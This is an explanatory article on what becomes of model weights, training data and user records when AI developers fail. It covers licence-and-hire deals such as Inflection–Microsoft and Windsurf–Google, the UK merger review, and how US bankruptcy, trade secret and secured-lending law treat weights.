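# What happens to model weights and intellectual property when AI developers fail

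## What a failed AI developer leaves behind

An AI developer is a company that trains artificial intelligence models or builds products on them. When such a company runs out of money, someone has to dispose of its trained models, the software and data behind them, and the records of the people who used them. A competitor may buy the whole business, a bankruptcy court may approve an auction, the founders may publish the model for anyone to download, or the files may sit on a rented server until the company stops paying for it. The subject draws on insolvency law, intellectual property law and AI safety. In June 2026, the law firm Morgan Lewis could point to virtually no bankruptcy cases that would guide courts on AI assets (*Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI*, 2026).

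An AI developer can fail without going bankrupt. In a licence-and-hire deal, a buyer licenses a developer's technology and hires its key staff without buying the company. Investors may get their money back, but the remaining company often has a name and a product but few people who could train another model. Such deals count as failures because control over the technology shifts and the remaining company may not last.

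In every case, it matters who gets the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and whether any rule requires the new holder to handle them carefully. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model, as Mint explains, and can alter it by training it on more data. That further training can stop a model from refusing dangerous requests. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the developer Anthropic, has named cyber and biological attacks as possible misuses of models whose weights are public. The same concern applies to a private buyer with bad intentions or poor security.

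### What the developer owns and what it only uses

A developer that has trained a model from scratch, called a base model, leaves the most behind. It holds the weights and usually the code that produced them, though its rights in the training data may be weaker.

Many AI companies own less than a developer that trains its own model. *AI Assets in Bankruptcy*, an article for insolvency lawyers by Chafetz, Mushahwar and colleagues, describes two common arrangements. In one, the company has licensed a closed model from another firm and fine-tuned it, which means training it further for a particular purpose. The company holds the resulting files, but its rights in them depend on the original model's licence. In the other, the company sends its customers' requests over the internet to a model that someone else runs, and it holds no weights. If that company fails, a buyer gets at most its contract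 for access, and only if the contract can be transferred. Chafetz and colleagues deliberately leave out developers that both train and serve their own models, whose failure would put the most capable weights at stake.

Real companies mix these arrangements. Character.AI, a chatbot company, started by training its own models. In August 2024 it announced that it would use more of other firms' models alongside its own, because so many were now available (quoted in Willison 2024). A year later, Futurism reported that its chief executive said the company relied more than ever on open models such as DeepSeek and Meta's Llama. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, and the models on its sale list are probably a mixture of its own base weights and altered versions of models that anyone can download.

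A fine-tuned model also carries the licence of its base model. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, published the weights of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026. The licence, quoted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026), requires some businesses to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before they make commercial use of K3 or anything derived from it. This applies to businesses that sell access to models and whose group revenue exceeds $20 million in any twelve months. A small start-up could therefore fine-tune K3 without this agreement and then fail, while a cloud company bidding for the fine-tuned model would need one to use it commercially.

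Training code and training data matter most to a buyer who wants to build the next model. They include the tools that collect raw text and images, the pipelines that clean them, and the labels that people or software add. The law firm Spencer Fane says most of a failed AI company's value is in its data and fine-tuned weights, whereas an older software firm's value was in its code and customer list. But much of that data is licensed from others, and according to Baker Donelson's *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI*, data licences often limit use to the original licensee and prohibit transfer, so a dataset that was valuable to the developer may bring its creditors nothing.

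User records are a separate asset and are often contested. Exame's *Character.AI tem leilão marcado e oferta inclui chats* (2026) describes the contract for the sale of Character.AI's platform. The contract covers account details, user-made characters and the content of conversations, as well as the apps, the platform software, the training sets and the models with their parameters (the learned numbers).

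Bankruptcy lawyers pay less attention to safety classifiers, the smaller models that screen what users type and what the main model answers. These usually run as separate software on the developer's servers, and in the Character.AI contract they would presumably fall under the platform software. A buyer who takes only the main model's weights does not automatically receive the classifiers, and the model can run without them. The weights do retain any cautious behavior the developer trained into the main model.

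The last item is the staff's know-how. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing trends, estimates that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only about a tenth of this went on the final training runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models it never released. A competitor who learns which ideas worked could therefore repeat the result for a fraction of the original cost. No court can auction this knowledge, because employees are free to leave. At Character.AI, 66 of 86 staff had moved to Disney by November 2026, and Realtid's *Disney tog 66 av 86 anställda* puts their expected pay at $180 million over three years, compared with the $20 million that Disney offered for a licence to the technology. The pay also covers future work, so the nine-to-one ratio is not a price for know-how alone,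 but it suggests that Disney wanted the staff more than the licence.

### Why weights are unusual property

Model weights are expensive to produce but take up little storage. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its 1.56-terabyte file fits on a portable drive. DeepSeek's V4 Flash, a smaller model from April 2026, needs only 160 gigabytes (Willison, 2026, *DeepSeek V4*). Epoch AI estimates that xAI spent $490 million to train Grok 4, a different model. Some training runs are cheaper: in late 2025, Arcee AI, a start-up of about 30 people, bet much of its remaining cash on a 33-day run that cost roughly $20 million and produced a file one employee could carry out of the building.

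The weights can also be copied perfectly. When a developer sells them, the buyer receives a duplicate, and the original stays on the seller's servers, in its backups and perhaps on an engineer's laptop until someone deletes it. A contract can require deletion, but the buyer has no reliable way to check that every copy is gone. Some customers may also have arranged in advance to receive a copy. Baker Donelson recommends that companies that depend on a vendor's model negotiate escrow, in which a third party keeps the code or weights and hands them over if the vendor becomes insolvent.

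A buyer can run the model without the people who made it. On the day Moonshot published K3, seven providers were already offering it through OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models, most of them at Moonshot's own price. The hardware is expensive but on general sale, and the page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* in Dell's model catalogue lists a Dell server with Nvidia B300 chips as a compatible platform. Training takes far more hardware. Arcee needed 2,048 of those chips to train a model much smaller than the leading ones. This difference makes a second-hand copy attractive to a buyer who could never have trained the original. Improving the model is harder than running it, and the loss of the original staff would matter more for that work.

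Finally, Baker Donelson warns that AI assets depreciate rapidly as newer models emerge, and that a model's worth may collapse if key engineers leave. In April 2026 Willison thought DeepSeek's V4 Pro, at 1.6 trillion parameters, was the largest open-weight model; K3 passed it three months later. Size is a crude measure of value, but a creditor who waits through a year of litigation will sell into a market with better and cheaper alternatives. This favours quick sales, which leave little time to examine a buyer.

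A model that could help with a cyberattack at release can still do so two years later, when it has little commercial value and its owner has little reason to spend money guarding it. Baker Donelson observes that distressed companies have often cut security spending and staff by the time they file for bankruptcy. But an old model adds less danger once equally capable ones are free to download, so the concern is greatest for a model that was well ahead of the public ones when its developer collapsed.

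### The possible ends

The outcomes below run roughly from those that keep the business together to those that leave no business at all.

| Outcome | Who decides | Who holds a copy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase of the whole company | Directors and shareholders | The company, under its new owner |
| Licence-and-hire deal | Directors, plus the staff who agree to move | The remaining company, and the licensee if the licence includes the weights |
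| Sale of assets outside court | Directors, usually with the lenders' consent | The buyer, and the seller until it deletes its files |
| Chapter 11 sale | The company proposes and a judge approves | The winning bidder and any licensee |
| Chapter 7 liquidation | A trustee, under court supervision | Whoever buys from the trustee, if anyone does |
| Open release | Whoever controls the files and the rights | Everyone who downloads them |
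| Shelving or deletion | Directors or a trustee, or a cloud host after unpaid bills | The dormant company, or nobody |

A buyer of the whole company takes its shares, so the company keeps its contracts, debts and lawsuits along with the weights. This is the simplest outcome for continuity, but often the least attractive to a buyer who fears the lawsuits. Licence-and-hire deals avoid that burden. PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs* counted at least six such deals between early 2024 and the summer of 2025, and described the start-ups left behind as often struggling to survive. Google paid $2.4 billion for a licence from one of them, the coding-software maker Windsurf, and hired its top executives. Another start-up, Cognition, then bought what remained.

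Directors can also sell selected assets without going to court. A secured lender, however, has a lien, which is a right to take and sell particular property if the debtor does not pay. If the lien covers the model weights, the lender can block their sale or end up selling them itself.

A bankruptcy filing changes who controls the company and for whose benefit. Everything the company owns or has rights in when it files becomes the estate. The U.S. Courts' *Bankruptcy Basics Glossary* includes property held by another person in the estate, so the developer's weights are still part of it when they are stored on a cloud host's servers. Filing also automatically halts lawsuits and debt collection against the company.

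Chapter 11 is the US procedure in which a company keeps operating while it reorganises or sells its assets under court supervision. The existing management normally stays, with the powers and duties of a trustee, according to the U.S. Courts' *Chapter 11* guide. To sell assets, the company often agrees a minimum price with a first bidder, called a stalking horse, and then invites higher offers. A new company called Smirks and Pangs opened the bidding for Character.AI's platform at $10 million. By 2 December 2026 it had won with a bid of $24.7 million in cash, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*, but the judge had not yet approved the sale.

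In Chapter 7 the business normally closes. According to the U.S. Courts' *Process* guide, a trustee takes over the estate, turns it into cash and then pays the creditors. Guidance from U.S. Courts describes the trustee as a fiduciary who must protect the interests of the estate's beneficiaries, chiefly the creditors. A trustee who receives two lawful bids for a set of weights therefore has a reason to prefer the higher one, whoever made it. The best-known AI case of this kind, that of Builder.ai's parent company in 2025, did not test whether a trustee would do so, because it mainly concerned allegations that the company had exaggerated its AI.

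Open release means publishing the weights for anyone to download, under a licence that may restrict their use. Founders sometimes prefer it to letting the work disappear. After a bankruptcy filing, they have less freedom to do this because the weights belong to the estate and giving them away earns the creditors nothing. A leak also makes the weights available to anyone, but without permission, and neither a release nor a leak can be undone.

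A model may be shelved when no buyer appears or the owner loses interest. When Character.AI filed, it said it would wind down its platform if no one bid to keep it running, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026). Winding down a service ends public access to the model, but someone must still decide to erase the weights, and an insolvent company may have no one left with that job.

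One company can go through several of these outcomes. Google hired Character.AI's founders and took a licence in 2024, two years before the case reached a judge. If the court approves the pending sales, Disney will have a licence too, and Smirks and Pangs will own the platform and its models. Depending on what each licence covers, three companies could then hold parts of the same technology.

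## How Inflection and Windsurf licensed their technology while staff left

Inflection AI was one of the first well-known developers to lose most of its staff through a licence-and-hire deal. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, started it in 2022 with the investor Reid Hoffman and the researcher Karén Simonyan. Inflection trained its own models and used them to run Pi, a free chatbot designed for supportive conversation. The company reached a $4 billion valuation when it was barely a year old, according to Observer's *Inflection AI’s Second Act With CEO Sean White* (2026). In March 2024 Microsoft hired Suleyman, Simonyan and most of Inflection's 70 employees, and paid to license the company's technology.

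### What Microsoft paid for

Microsoft's deal with Inflection consisted of several contracts. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which reviews mergers, obtained the details, and its *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) is the fullest public account. One contract gave Microsoft a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's intellectual property. In another, Inflection and its shareholders gave up any claims against Microsoft for recruiting the staff. Microsoft also enlarged an existing line of credit to Inflection and relaxed the limits on how Inflection could spend it. Finally, Microsoft agreed to temporarily lend back some of the engineers it had just hired, so that they could help Inflection's new staff.

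The CMA blacked out the prices in its published decision, so the usual figures come from the press. Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Pay Inflection AI $650 Million After Hiring Staff* (2024) attributes the $650 million total to one person familiar with the deal. Lessin, Mascarenhas and Holmes reported about the same amount in *Microsoft Agreed to Pay Inflection $650 Million While Hiring Its Staff*. The Bloomberg text in South China Morning Post's *Microsoft to pay Inflection AI US$650 million after hiring most of staff* cites an unnamed source for the split, which was $620 million for the licence and around $30 million for the waiver over hiring. The CMA confirmed that Microsoft owed a separate payment under each of the two contracts.

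Inflection's investors reportedly made a small profit. Maginative's *Microsoft Reportedly Paying Inflection $650 Million for AI Talent and Tech* put the return at 1.5 times the investment for the first major funding round and 1.1 times for the $1.3 billion round of 2023. Repaying the 2023 round at that rate would have taken $1.43 billion, more than twice the $650 million Microsoft reportedly paid. According to *Microsoft Absorbs Inflection*, Inflection would add its own cash, which would have had to cover about $780 million for that round alone. Inflection may still have had that much, since it had raised the money only the year before. Some investors may also have settled on other terms.

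Accounts of who left differ slightly. Hoffman, who kept his board seat, seems to have been the only founder who stayed, though Observer describes him as the only person who did. Microsoft made offers to every employee and told the CMA that some had stayed at Inflection or gone elsewhere. The CMA says Microsoft hired almost all of the team.

### Whether Microsoft received the weights

Inflection gave Microsoft a non-exclusive licence, which let Microsoft use the technology while Inflection still owned it. Inflection could also keep using the technology and license it to others, which an exclusive licence would have prevented. If Microsoft also received the weights, both companies could then run the model and each had a copy to protect.

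Microsoft probably did receive Inflection's weights, though neither company has confirmed it publicly. The CMA found that the licence covered all of Inflection's intellectual property relevant to developing chatbots and foundation models (large general-purpose models). According to Maginative, Microsoft could reuse this property and sell it on Azure, its cloud service. *Microsoft Absorbs Inflection* describes the licence as permission to serve Inflection's models, including Inflection-2.5, the newest at the time. Microsoft would need the weights to serve the models itself. But Inflection could have run the model on servers it rented from Azure, in which case Microsoft would have stored the weights without necessarily having use of them.

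Microsoft gave the CMA a different reason for the licence, saying it wanted the former Inflection employees to be free to use their know-how without the risk of litigation. If that was the whole purpose, the licence was mainly a promise not to sue, and Microsoft might never have run the weights. The $620 million fee gives this account some support. The Decoder thought it excessive for a non-exclusive licence to models that could not compete with those of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. If the fee was excessive, Microsoft was probably paying for the people who made the models.

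Few of the licence's terms are public. It covers Inflection's intellectual property as it stood on the date of the agreement, so models that Inflection trained later should fall outside it. The CMA redacted the list of items covered and some of the rights that came with them. Nothing published shows how securely Microsoft must store any weights it received, whether it may pass them on, or whether it must delete them. It is also unclear what would happen to the licence if Inflection went bankrupt, although US bankruptcy law lets some licensees keep using what they have licensed.

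### What became of Inflection and its models

Inflection kept its chatbot, Pi, along with Pi's users and their data. Microsoft told the CMA that it had no plan to move those users to its own service, and that an outright purchase would have brought it little because it already had its own chatbot, Copilot. Inflection also remained free to develop its models and sell access to them.

Inflection had far fewer resources after the deal. It had previously worked with Nvidia and the cloud company CoreWeave on what it called one of the largest computing clusters in the world. The CMA found that Microsoft acquired access to computing clusters as well as staff, though the details are redacted. Daily Maverick reported that Inflection was trying to offload some of its remaining capacity and wanted a partial refund from CoreWeave. Reducing capacity made financial sense for a company giving up large training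 runs, but it also made a successor to Inflection-2.5 less likely.

Inflection AI promised no immediate changes to its Pi chatbot in *The new Inflection*, the statement announcing its founders' departure. Five months later, it limited free use of Pi, as Axios reported in *Inflection caps its Pi chatbot amid enterprise pivot* (2024), and supported a tool for exporting conversations so that users could take their data elsewhere. Sean White, the new chief executive, wanted to use fewer expensive chips while the company looked for business customers.

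In October 2024 Inflection AI opened its models to outside developers and launched a product for businesses. Maginative's *Inflection AI Unveils Enterprise Offering with New Inflection 3.0 Models* describes the product as "fully ownable", meaning that a customer could fine-tune the model and keep control of the result. Customers could also run the models on their own premises or in private clouds, according to Tech Brew's *Inflection’s CEO on how the startup has pivoted in the past year* (2025). Each such installation normally puts another copy of the weights outside the developer's servers. Inflection's new business may therefore have spread its models further than the Microsoft licence did, although it is unclear how many customers installed them this way.

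Inflection was still operating in August 2026, with about 60 staff and no new funding, according to Observer. It had 70 staff before the deal, but very few of them can still be there. Inflection AI (2026) said in July, when it announced a product called Pi Journeys, that Pi ran on "custom fine-tuned models". It did not name the base models, which could be its own or open models from another developer. Outsiders cannot tell whether Inflection-2.5 is still in use, is in storage or no longer exists.

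### How Google and Cognition divided Windsurf

Windsurf, formerly called Codeium, made AI software that helps programmers write code. In early May 2025 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy it for $3 billion, as *Powers Realign in AI-Assisted Coding* recounts. The purchase never closed. OpenAI's exclusivity period had expired by 11 July, according to Fortune (2025). Particle.news' *Google Secures Windsurf Leadership and Technology in $2.4 Billion Deal* links the lapse to disputes with Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, over access to intellectual property. That account comes from a news aggregator and remains unconfirmed. If it is right, Microsoft's existing rights over OpenAI's technology were enough to hold up the sale.

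Google made its own deal as soon as OpenAI's exclusivity ended. It hired Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, his co-founder Douglas Chen and a small group of their colleagues to work on AI coding at Google DeepMind. It also took a non-exclusive licence to Windsurf's technology. Bloomberg's *Google Is Said to Pay $2.4 Billion for Windsurf Assets, Talent* (2025) reported that Google took no stake in the company.

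Reports differ on what the $2.4 billion covered. Reuters' *Google hires Windsurf execs in $2.4 billion deal* describes the whole sum as licence fees. The Decoder's *OpenAI loses out as Google hires Windsurf's CEO and top talent*, which relies on The Information, says it also covers several years of pay for the people who moved. ETCentric's *Cognition Acquires Windsurf Following Google Licensing Deal* also includes both licence fees and pay. The broader description seems more likely, which would make $2.4 billion the price of the whole deal, not just the licence. Even so, Google agreed to pay 80% of OpenAI's reported offer without getting the company, its customers or exclusive use of its technology.

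Most of Windsurf's 250 employees were to stay, according to Entrepreneur's *Google Swoops in to Make a $2.4 Billion Deal With a Startup*, and the head of business, Jeff Wang, became interim chief executive. Within days, Cognition, the start-up behind the coding agent Devin, announced that it would buy what remained for an undisclosed price. Cognition got the product, most of the workforce and ownership of the technology. That ownership would normally be subject to Google's licence, so Google, a much larger competitor, could keep using the technology.

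Less is publicly known about Windsurf's weights than about Inflection's, because no regulator has published the contracts. Reuters refers to "some of Windsurf's technology" and ETCentric to its core technology, but neither mentions model weights. Google already had leading models, so it may have cared more about the software around the model and the engineers who understood it than about the weights.

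Amazon's deal with Adept in June 2024 had the same structure. Adept was developing AI agents that could operate ordinary software for a user. Amazon hired Adept's chief executive, David Luan, and several colleagues, and took a non-exclusive licence to the company's agent technology, its models and some of its datasets. A licensee that has the datasets can train the next model as well as run the existing one. Adept carried on with a smaller team. Unlike Windsurf, it did not find a buyer for the rest of the company within days.

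### Why the UK treated the hiring as a merger

Microsoft argued that the Inflection deal gave it only "bare assets", the staff and permissions that any growing company might obtain on the open market. In its view, the deal was not the purchase of one company by another, which competition authorities normally review. Microsoft said the employees had resigned individually and accepted individual offers, none of which depended on how many others accepted, and that Inflection still owned its products and controlled their commercial future.

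The CMA disagreed. UK merger law applies when two enterprises cease to be distinct, and it defines an enterprise as the activities of a business, or part of them, so an enterprise does not have to be a legal company. The UK Supreme Court had considered the difference between an enterprise and bare assets in a 2015 case about the ferry operator SeaFrance. Following that case, the CMA asked whether Microsoft got more from the combination than it could have by buying each part separately, and whether the extra benefit came from the parts having worked together before.

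The CMA decided that both were true. Microsoft had obtained a team with established projects, shared know-how and its own ways of working, which could start on Microsoft's products immediately. An employer that recruits 70 engineers one at a time does not get this. The CMA gave little weight to the individual offers, because Microsoft had secured the waiver before approaching the whole staff. It also gave little weight to the team's move from Pi to Copilot, because the team was continuing the same kind of consumer product.

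According to the CMA, hiring the team could have been enough on its own to bring the deal under UK merger review. The licence strengthened the case for review because it let the engineers build on their earlier work. The CMA gave more weight to the team because AI technology goes out of date quickly, and rights in a model are unlikely to keep their competitive value without people who can develop it. A future buyer therefore could not safely assume that leaving out the licence would avoid UK review.

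The law also sets a minimum size for deals over which the CMA has jurisdiction. The Inflection deal failed the test based on UK turnover, so the CMA used a second test, which requires the merged businesses to supply at least 25% of some category of goods or services in the UK. It chose visits to chatbot websites in February 2024 as the measure. Microsoft and Inflection together had between 60% and 70% of visits, but only because the CMA counted ChatGPT as Microsoft's, reasoning that Microsoft's investment gave it influence over OpenAI. Copilot and Pi had no more than 5% each, so without ChatGPT the CMA would have needed another measure to claim jurisdiction. A buyer without a large market share could therefore make a similar deal and escape this test.

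In September 2024 the CMA cleared the deal without a longer investigation because it saw no realistic prospect of a substantial loss of competition. Inflection's chatbot, Pi, ranked tenth among the 14 chatbots the CMA compared and was far smaller than the ninth. Its share was not growing, while many competitors were gaining visitors. Inflection considered Pi's emotional intelligence its main advantage, but competitors told the CMA that other chatbots had similar abilities. Potential business customers saw nothing in Inflection's models that more established suppliers could not offer.

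The CMA's clearance shows that merger review is a limited safeguard for model weights. The CMA asked whether customers would lose a useful competitor. A deal involving a weak developer is likely to pass that test, however capable or poorly protected the developer's model is. The CMA did not have to consider whether Inflection could still keep its weights secure after losing almost all of its engineers, and it attached no conditions about the weights.

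### Scrutiny in the United States

American lawyers raised the same question as soon as Microsoft announced the deal. Fortune (2024) said it was impossible to imagine Microsoft buying Inflection outright without a challenge from regulators. In January 2024, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two US competition authorities, had begun an inquiry into Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic.

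US law generally requires advance notice of large purchases of shares or assets, but hiring people is not such a purchase, and a non-exclusive licence generally isn't either. In June 2024 the press reported that the FTC was looking into whether Microsoft had arranged the Inflection deal to avoid giving notice. Microsoft told the CMA that it wanted the team and had no use for a second chatbot. The CMA found that Microsoft's internal documents supported these reasons "to an extent", but that some pointed to further motives, which the CMA blacked out. Both explanations could be true, since a buyer that wants only the staff also saves time by avoiding a review.

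No US authority had undone the deal by August 2026, when Inflection was still a separate company under White. By then, a reversal would have been hard to order. A court could cancel the licence and require Microsoft to delete any weights it held, but it could hardly make the engineers return to a company they had left more than two years earlier.

### Whether the deals hollow out the seller

Critics of these deals argue that the buyer takes what made the company valuable and leaves its name and costs behind. The Decoder called the Inflection deal a covert takeover. The CMA cleared the deal, but its reasoning lends weight to the criticism, because a model loses value when the company that keeps it loses the team behind it. Inflection needed to borrow its former engineers from Microsoft, cut back its computing and limited its free chatbot within six months. Windsurf kept far more of its staff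 but gave up its independence within days of losing its founders.

Defenders of the deals can reply that the sellers had few better options. The CMA concluded that Inflection would have struggled to win customers and carry out its plans on its own. The deal returned money to investors and gave the team enough resources to keep working on consumer AI. A company that ran out of money might have repaid its investors nothing and left its weights to whoever bid for them. Inflection's survival also counts against the strongest version of the criticism, since two and a half years later it still had a product and a staff, although it no longer competed to build leading models.

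Another argument for these deals is that they improve safety by moving the technology to large companies that can afford to protect it. This is reasonable for the engineers' know-how but only partly true for the weights, because a non-exclusive licence gives the buyer a well-defended copy while the smaller company keeps the original. The smaller company may now have fewer people to guard that original and more reason to sell access or hand out copies. The danger was probably small with Inflection, because its best model in March 2024 was roughly comparable to many competitors' models and developers have since published far more capable ones. With a more advanced model, the buyer could reduce the danger by also paying to secure or delete the remaining copy.

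## How US bankruptcy law treats weights, code and data

Inflection and Windsurf chose their own buyers and negotiated their own terms. A developer that files for bankruptcy in the United States loses much of that freedom, because its creditors can object and a judge must approve any major sale. Congress enacted the Bankruptcy Code in 1978, and Chafetz and colleagues point out that its drafters did not have fine-tuned parameters in mind, so courts must apply rules written for patents, leases and factories to weights. Many of those rules refer to a trustee, which in Chapter 11 usually means the company's own management.

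### What the estate receives

Under the U.S. Code's *Title 11—Bankruptcy § 541* (2011), the estate of the debtor (the bankrupt company) includes even a copy of the company's weights on a former engineer's laptop. The estate also includes what its property produces, so a new version that the company trains from its old weights during the case should belong to the estate.

A company cannot keep its weights out of the bankruptcy estate by agreeing in advance to forfeit them when it becomes insolvent. This rule stops one creditor from arranging to take the best assets first, but it could also defeat a well-meant promise. If a developer had agreed to hand its model to a safety institute on the day it filed for bankruptcy, creditors could argue that the weights still belonged to the estate.

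Bankruptcy does not expand a company's property rights. Bloomberg Law's *The Toolbox*, citing the Supreme Court's 1979 decision in Butner v. United States, explains that state law usually determines what property a debtor has, while federal law defines some rights, such as patents. According to the legislative notes to section 541, any limit on the debtor's interest also binds the estate. For example, if the company could use a dataset only for research before filing, that restriction still applies afterward.

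A developer may also store a model that belongs to a customer. Inflection, for example, offered businesses versions of its models that they could fully own. If a developer with such a product failed, it could not sell a customer's version merely because the file was on its servers. Chafetz and colleagues cite In re Groves, a 2023 Florida ruling that a bankruptcy sale cannot transfer property that is not part of the estate.

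### Whether weights count as intellectual property

The Bankruptcy Code has its own definition of intellectual property, in section 101(35A), and some of a licensee's protection depends on it. The definition lists trade secrets, works of authorship under copyright law, inventions and processes under patent law, patent applications, plant varieties and mask works (chip layouts). Each counts only to the extent that other law protects it. Trademarks, data as such and weights are not on the list, so in practice weights have to qualify as a trade secret or a copyrighted work.

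Copyright covers the training code that programmers wrote. It is doubtful that it also covers weights, because a program calculates these numbers by repeatedly making a prediction, measuring the error and adjusting the numbers slightly. In Thaler v. Perlmutter (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that copyright requires a human author. That case was about an image whose applicant had named his machine as the sole author, so it did not decide whether copyright covers weights. The law firm Morgan Lewis cites the ruling when discussing AI-generated content, and the same reasoning could exclude numbers that a training program generates.

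A developer's choice of model design, training data and goal may not give it copyright in the weights. Copyright law protects computer programs and creative choices in selecting material for a compilation, but engineers do not select the individual weights, and they would get different ones if they repeated the training from another random starting point. Their contribution looks more like the design of a process, which copyright does not protect. A patent might cover a new training method, but not the particular weights it produces.

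### How a failing developer can lose its trade secret

Trade secret law suits weights better. The federal definition in *18 USC 1839* covers technical information such as programs, codes and compilations, and does not require a human author. The owner must take reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and the information must have economic value because it is secret. State laws set similar tests. Wisconsin, for example, requires efforts to keep the information secret that are reasonable under the circumstances, according to Galster and Hockersmith (2014).

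A company running out of money can fail this test by no longer paying for access controls, leaving departed engineers' accounts open, or letting prospective buyers download the model without a confidentiality agreement. If someone steals the weights, the company can sue the thief, but it cannot make the weights secret again once copies have spread widely. It could still sell its copy, but the buyer would have no trade secret to enforce against competitors running the same model. When a company has fine-tuned a public base model, only its own changes can be secret.

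Creditors therefore have a financial reason to pay for security during the case, but only while the model is worth more than it costs to guard.

### How lenders take liens on weights

Article 9 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states have adopted with some variations, governs most liens on property other than land. Weights would normally fall within its category of general intangibles, which includes software. A lender signs a security agreement with the company and files a public notice in the state where the company is incorporated, often Delaware. This filing "perfects" the lien, meaning it is enforceable against most other creditors.

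The doubt about copyright makes it harder for a lender to know where to file its lien. In the Peregrine case (1990), a federal court in California required lenders to record liens on registered copyrights at the US Copyright Office. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, held in World Auxiliary Power (2002) that a state filing is enough for unregistered copyrights. A cautious lender would file in both places if the developer had registered its code. If the lender failed to perfect its lien before the bankruptcy, section 544 of the Bankruptcy Code lets the trustee cancel it, and the lender would then share what is left with the ordinary creditors.

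Chafetz and colleagues also mention Article 12, a recent addition to the Uniform Commercial Code for digital assets such as cryptocurrency. Under it, a lender can perfect its lien by taking exclusive control of the asset. Weights seem a poor fit because anyone with another copy can run the model without the lender's permission.

A lien cannot give the lender more than the company had. Article 9 generally lets a lien attach to a non-transferable data licence, but the lender cannot force the licensor to deal with a new owner. A lien on future property usually does not cover what the company acquires after filing for bankruptcy, although section 552 extends it to the proceeds and products of property already covered. A court might therefore have to decide whether weights trained during the case are a product of the old weights or new property that is free of the lien.

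Outside bankruptcy, a lender can take the weights after a default and sell them privately. Article 9 requires a commercially reasonable sale, but no judge has to approve the buyer first.

### How the court sells the assets

Section 363 of Title 11 of the U.S. Code lets a company in bankruptcy sell property outside its ordinary business after notice and a hearing. The section doesn't list eligible bidders and sets no security requirements for buyers. The company usually asks the judge to approve bidding rules, such as a deposit and proof of funds. If bidders agree among themselves to control the price, the trustee can cancel the sale or recover the lost value. Foreign buyers may also face a national security review. Some large purchases require notice to the antitrust authorities, but the waiting period normally ends 15 days after they receive it.

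Campbell (2026), in *“Free and Clear” Does Not Mean Free of Every Obligation*, writes that courts look for a sound business reason, good faith, proper notice and a benefit to the estate when deciding whether to approve a sale. If a good-faith buyer completes the purchase and nobody has obtained a stay, a later reversal on appeal does not invalidate the sale. Even if a court ordered the buyer to return model weights, it could hardly recover every copy.

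Section 363(k) normally lets a lender with a lien on the assets being sold bid up to the full amount it is owed instead of paying cash, though the judge may limit the bid for cause. In 2014, a Delaware judge capped such a bid at $25 million in the bankruptcy of the carmaker Fisker Automotive. The lender had paid that amount for a claim of about $168 million, and an uncapped bid would have prevented an auction.

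Buyers like section 363 mainly because a court can remove other parties' interests in the property. The company must show that at least one of these conditions applies to each interest:

- Other law permits a sale free of it.
- Its holder consents.
- It is a lien, and the price exceeds the value of all liens on the property.
- There is a genuine dispute about it.
- A court could make its holder accept money instead.

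When the court removes a lien, the lender's claim normally moves to the money from the sale. Courts disagree about how easily a company can meet these conditions. In Clear Channel v. Knupfer (2008), an appellate panel in the Ninth Circuit required the price to exceed the full amount of the secured debts, even if the property was worth less. It also took a narrow view of when a court could make a lienholder accept money in place of its lien. In Urban Commons 2 West (2025), a New York bankruptcy court took a broader view. According to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *§ 363*, it accepted a foreclosure sale as a proceeding that could force a lienholder to do so.

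A sale order can clear many claims over the bankrupt company's past conduct, although disputes about successor liability remain. Spencer Fane's *The New Distressed Asset* warns buyers of models trained on unlicensed works that the order cannot license their own future copying. A novel's copyright, for example, belongs to the novelist and is not an interest in the developer's weights, so the court has no power to sell or remove it. If passages of the novel are recoverable from the weights, the buyer may infringe by duplicating the file or by letting the model reproduce those passages.

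The training data may be riskier to buy than the model. In Bartz v. Anthropic (2025), a federal judge in California found that training on books was fair use, but that keeping pirated copies in a permanent library was not. A buyer who takes pirated files along with the weights could itself face a copyright claim.

Infringement during the case can also reduce what creditors recover. The American Bankruptcy Institute's *The Monetization of Intellectual Property in Bankruptcy and Restructuring* (2022) explains that a copyright owner may be able to claim for continuing infringement as an administrative expense, which ranks ahead of ordinary debts. Infringement before the bankruptcy filing gives the owner only an unsecured claim. A developer that keeps running a disputed model while it looks for a buyer may therefore leave less for its other creditors.

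### Licences the developer depends on

An executory contract is one that both sides still have to perform to some extent. Under section 365 of the US Bankruptcy Code, a bankrupt company can either reject such a contract or assume it, which means keeping it and making good any defaults. The company can usually assign an assumed contract to a buyer, even if the contract forbids this.

Under the exception in section 365(c)(1), a bankrupt company cannot transfer a contract without the other party's consent if other law excuses that party from dealing with a replacement. Courts generally apply this exception to non-exclusive patent and copyright licences, because they treat the permission as personal to the licensee. The licensor of a closed base model can therefore normally block the transfer of the licence to a buyer, as can a publisher that licensed copyrighted articles for training.

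Courts disagree about whether a bankrupt company can keep a licence that it would have no right to assign. Morgan Lewis places the Third, Fourth, Ninth and Eleventh Circuits on the stricter side, where the company cannot keep such a licence even if it has no plan to assign it. In the Ninth Circuit's Catapult case (1999), an online gaming company could not keep its patent licences because the inventor refused consent. Delaware is in the Third Circuit, so a developer that files there may need a licensor's permission to keep using a model or dataset.

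The First and Fifth Circuits instead ask whether the company actually intends to assign the licence. In the First Circuit's Cambridge Biotech (1997), a competitor of Institut Pasteur, the licensor, bought the bankrupt licensee's shares. The licence survived because the same company still held it. A buyer could gain access to a model this way even if the model's owner would never have licensed it to that buyer directly. A New York bankruptcy court took a third approach in Footstar (2005), letting existing management keep a non-assignable contract but suggesting that a trustee could not.

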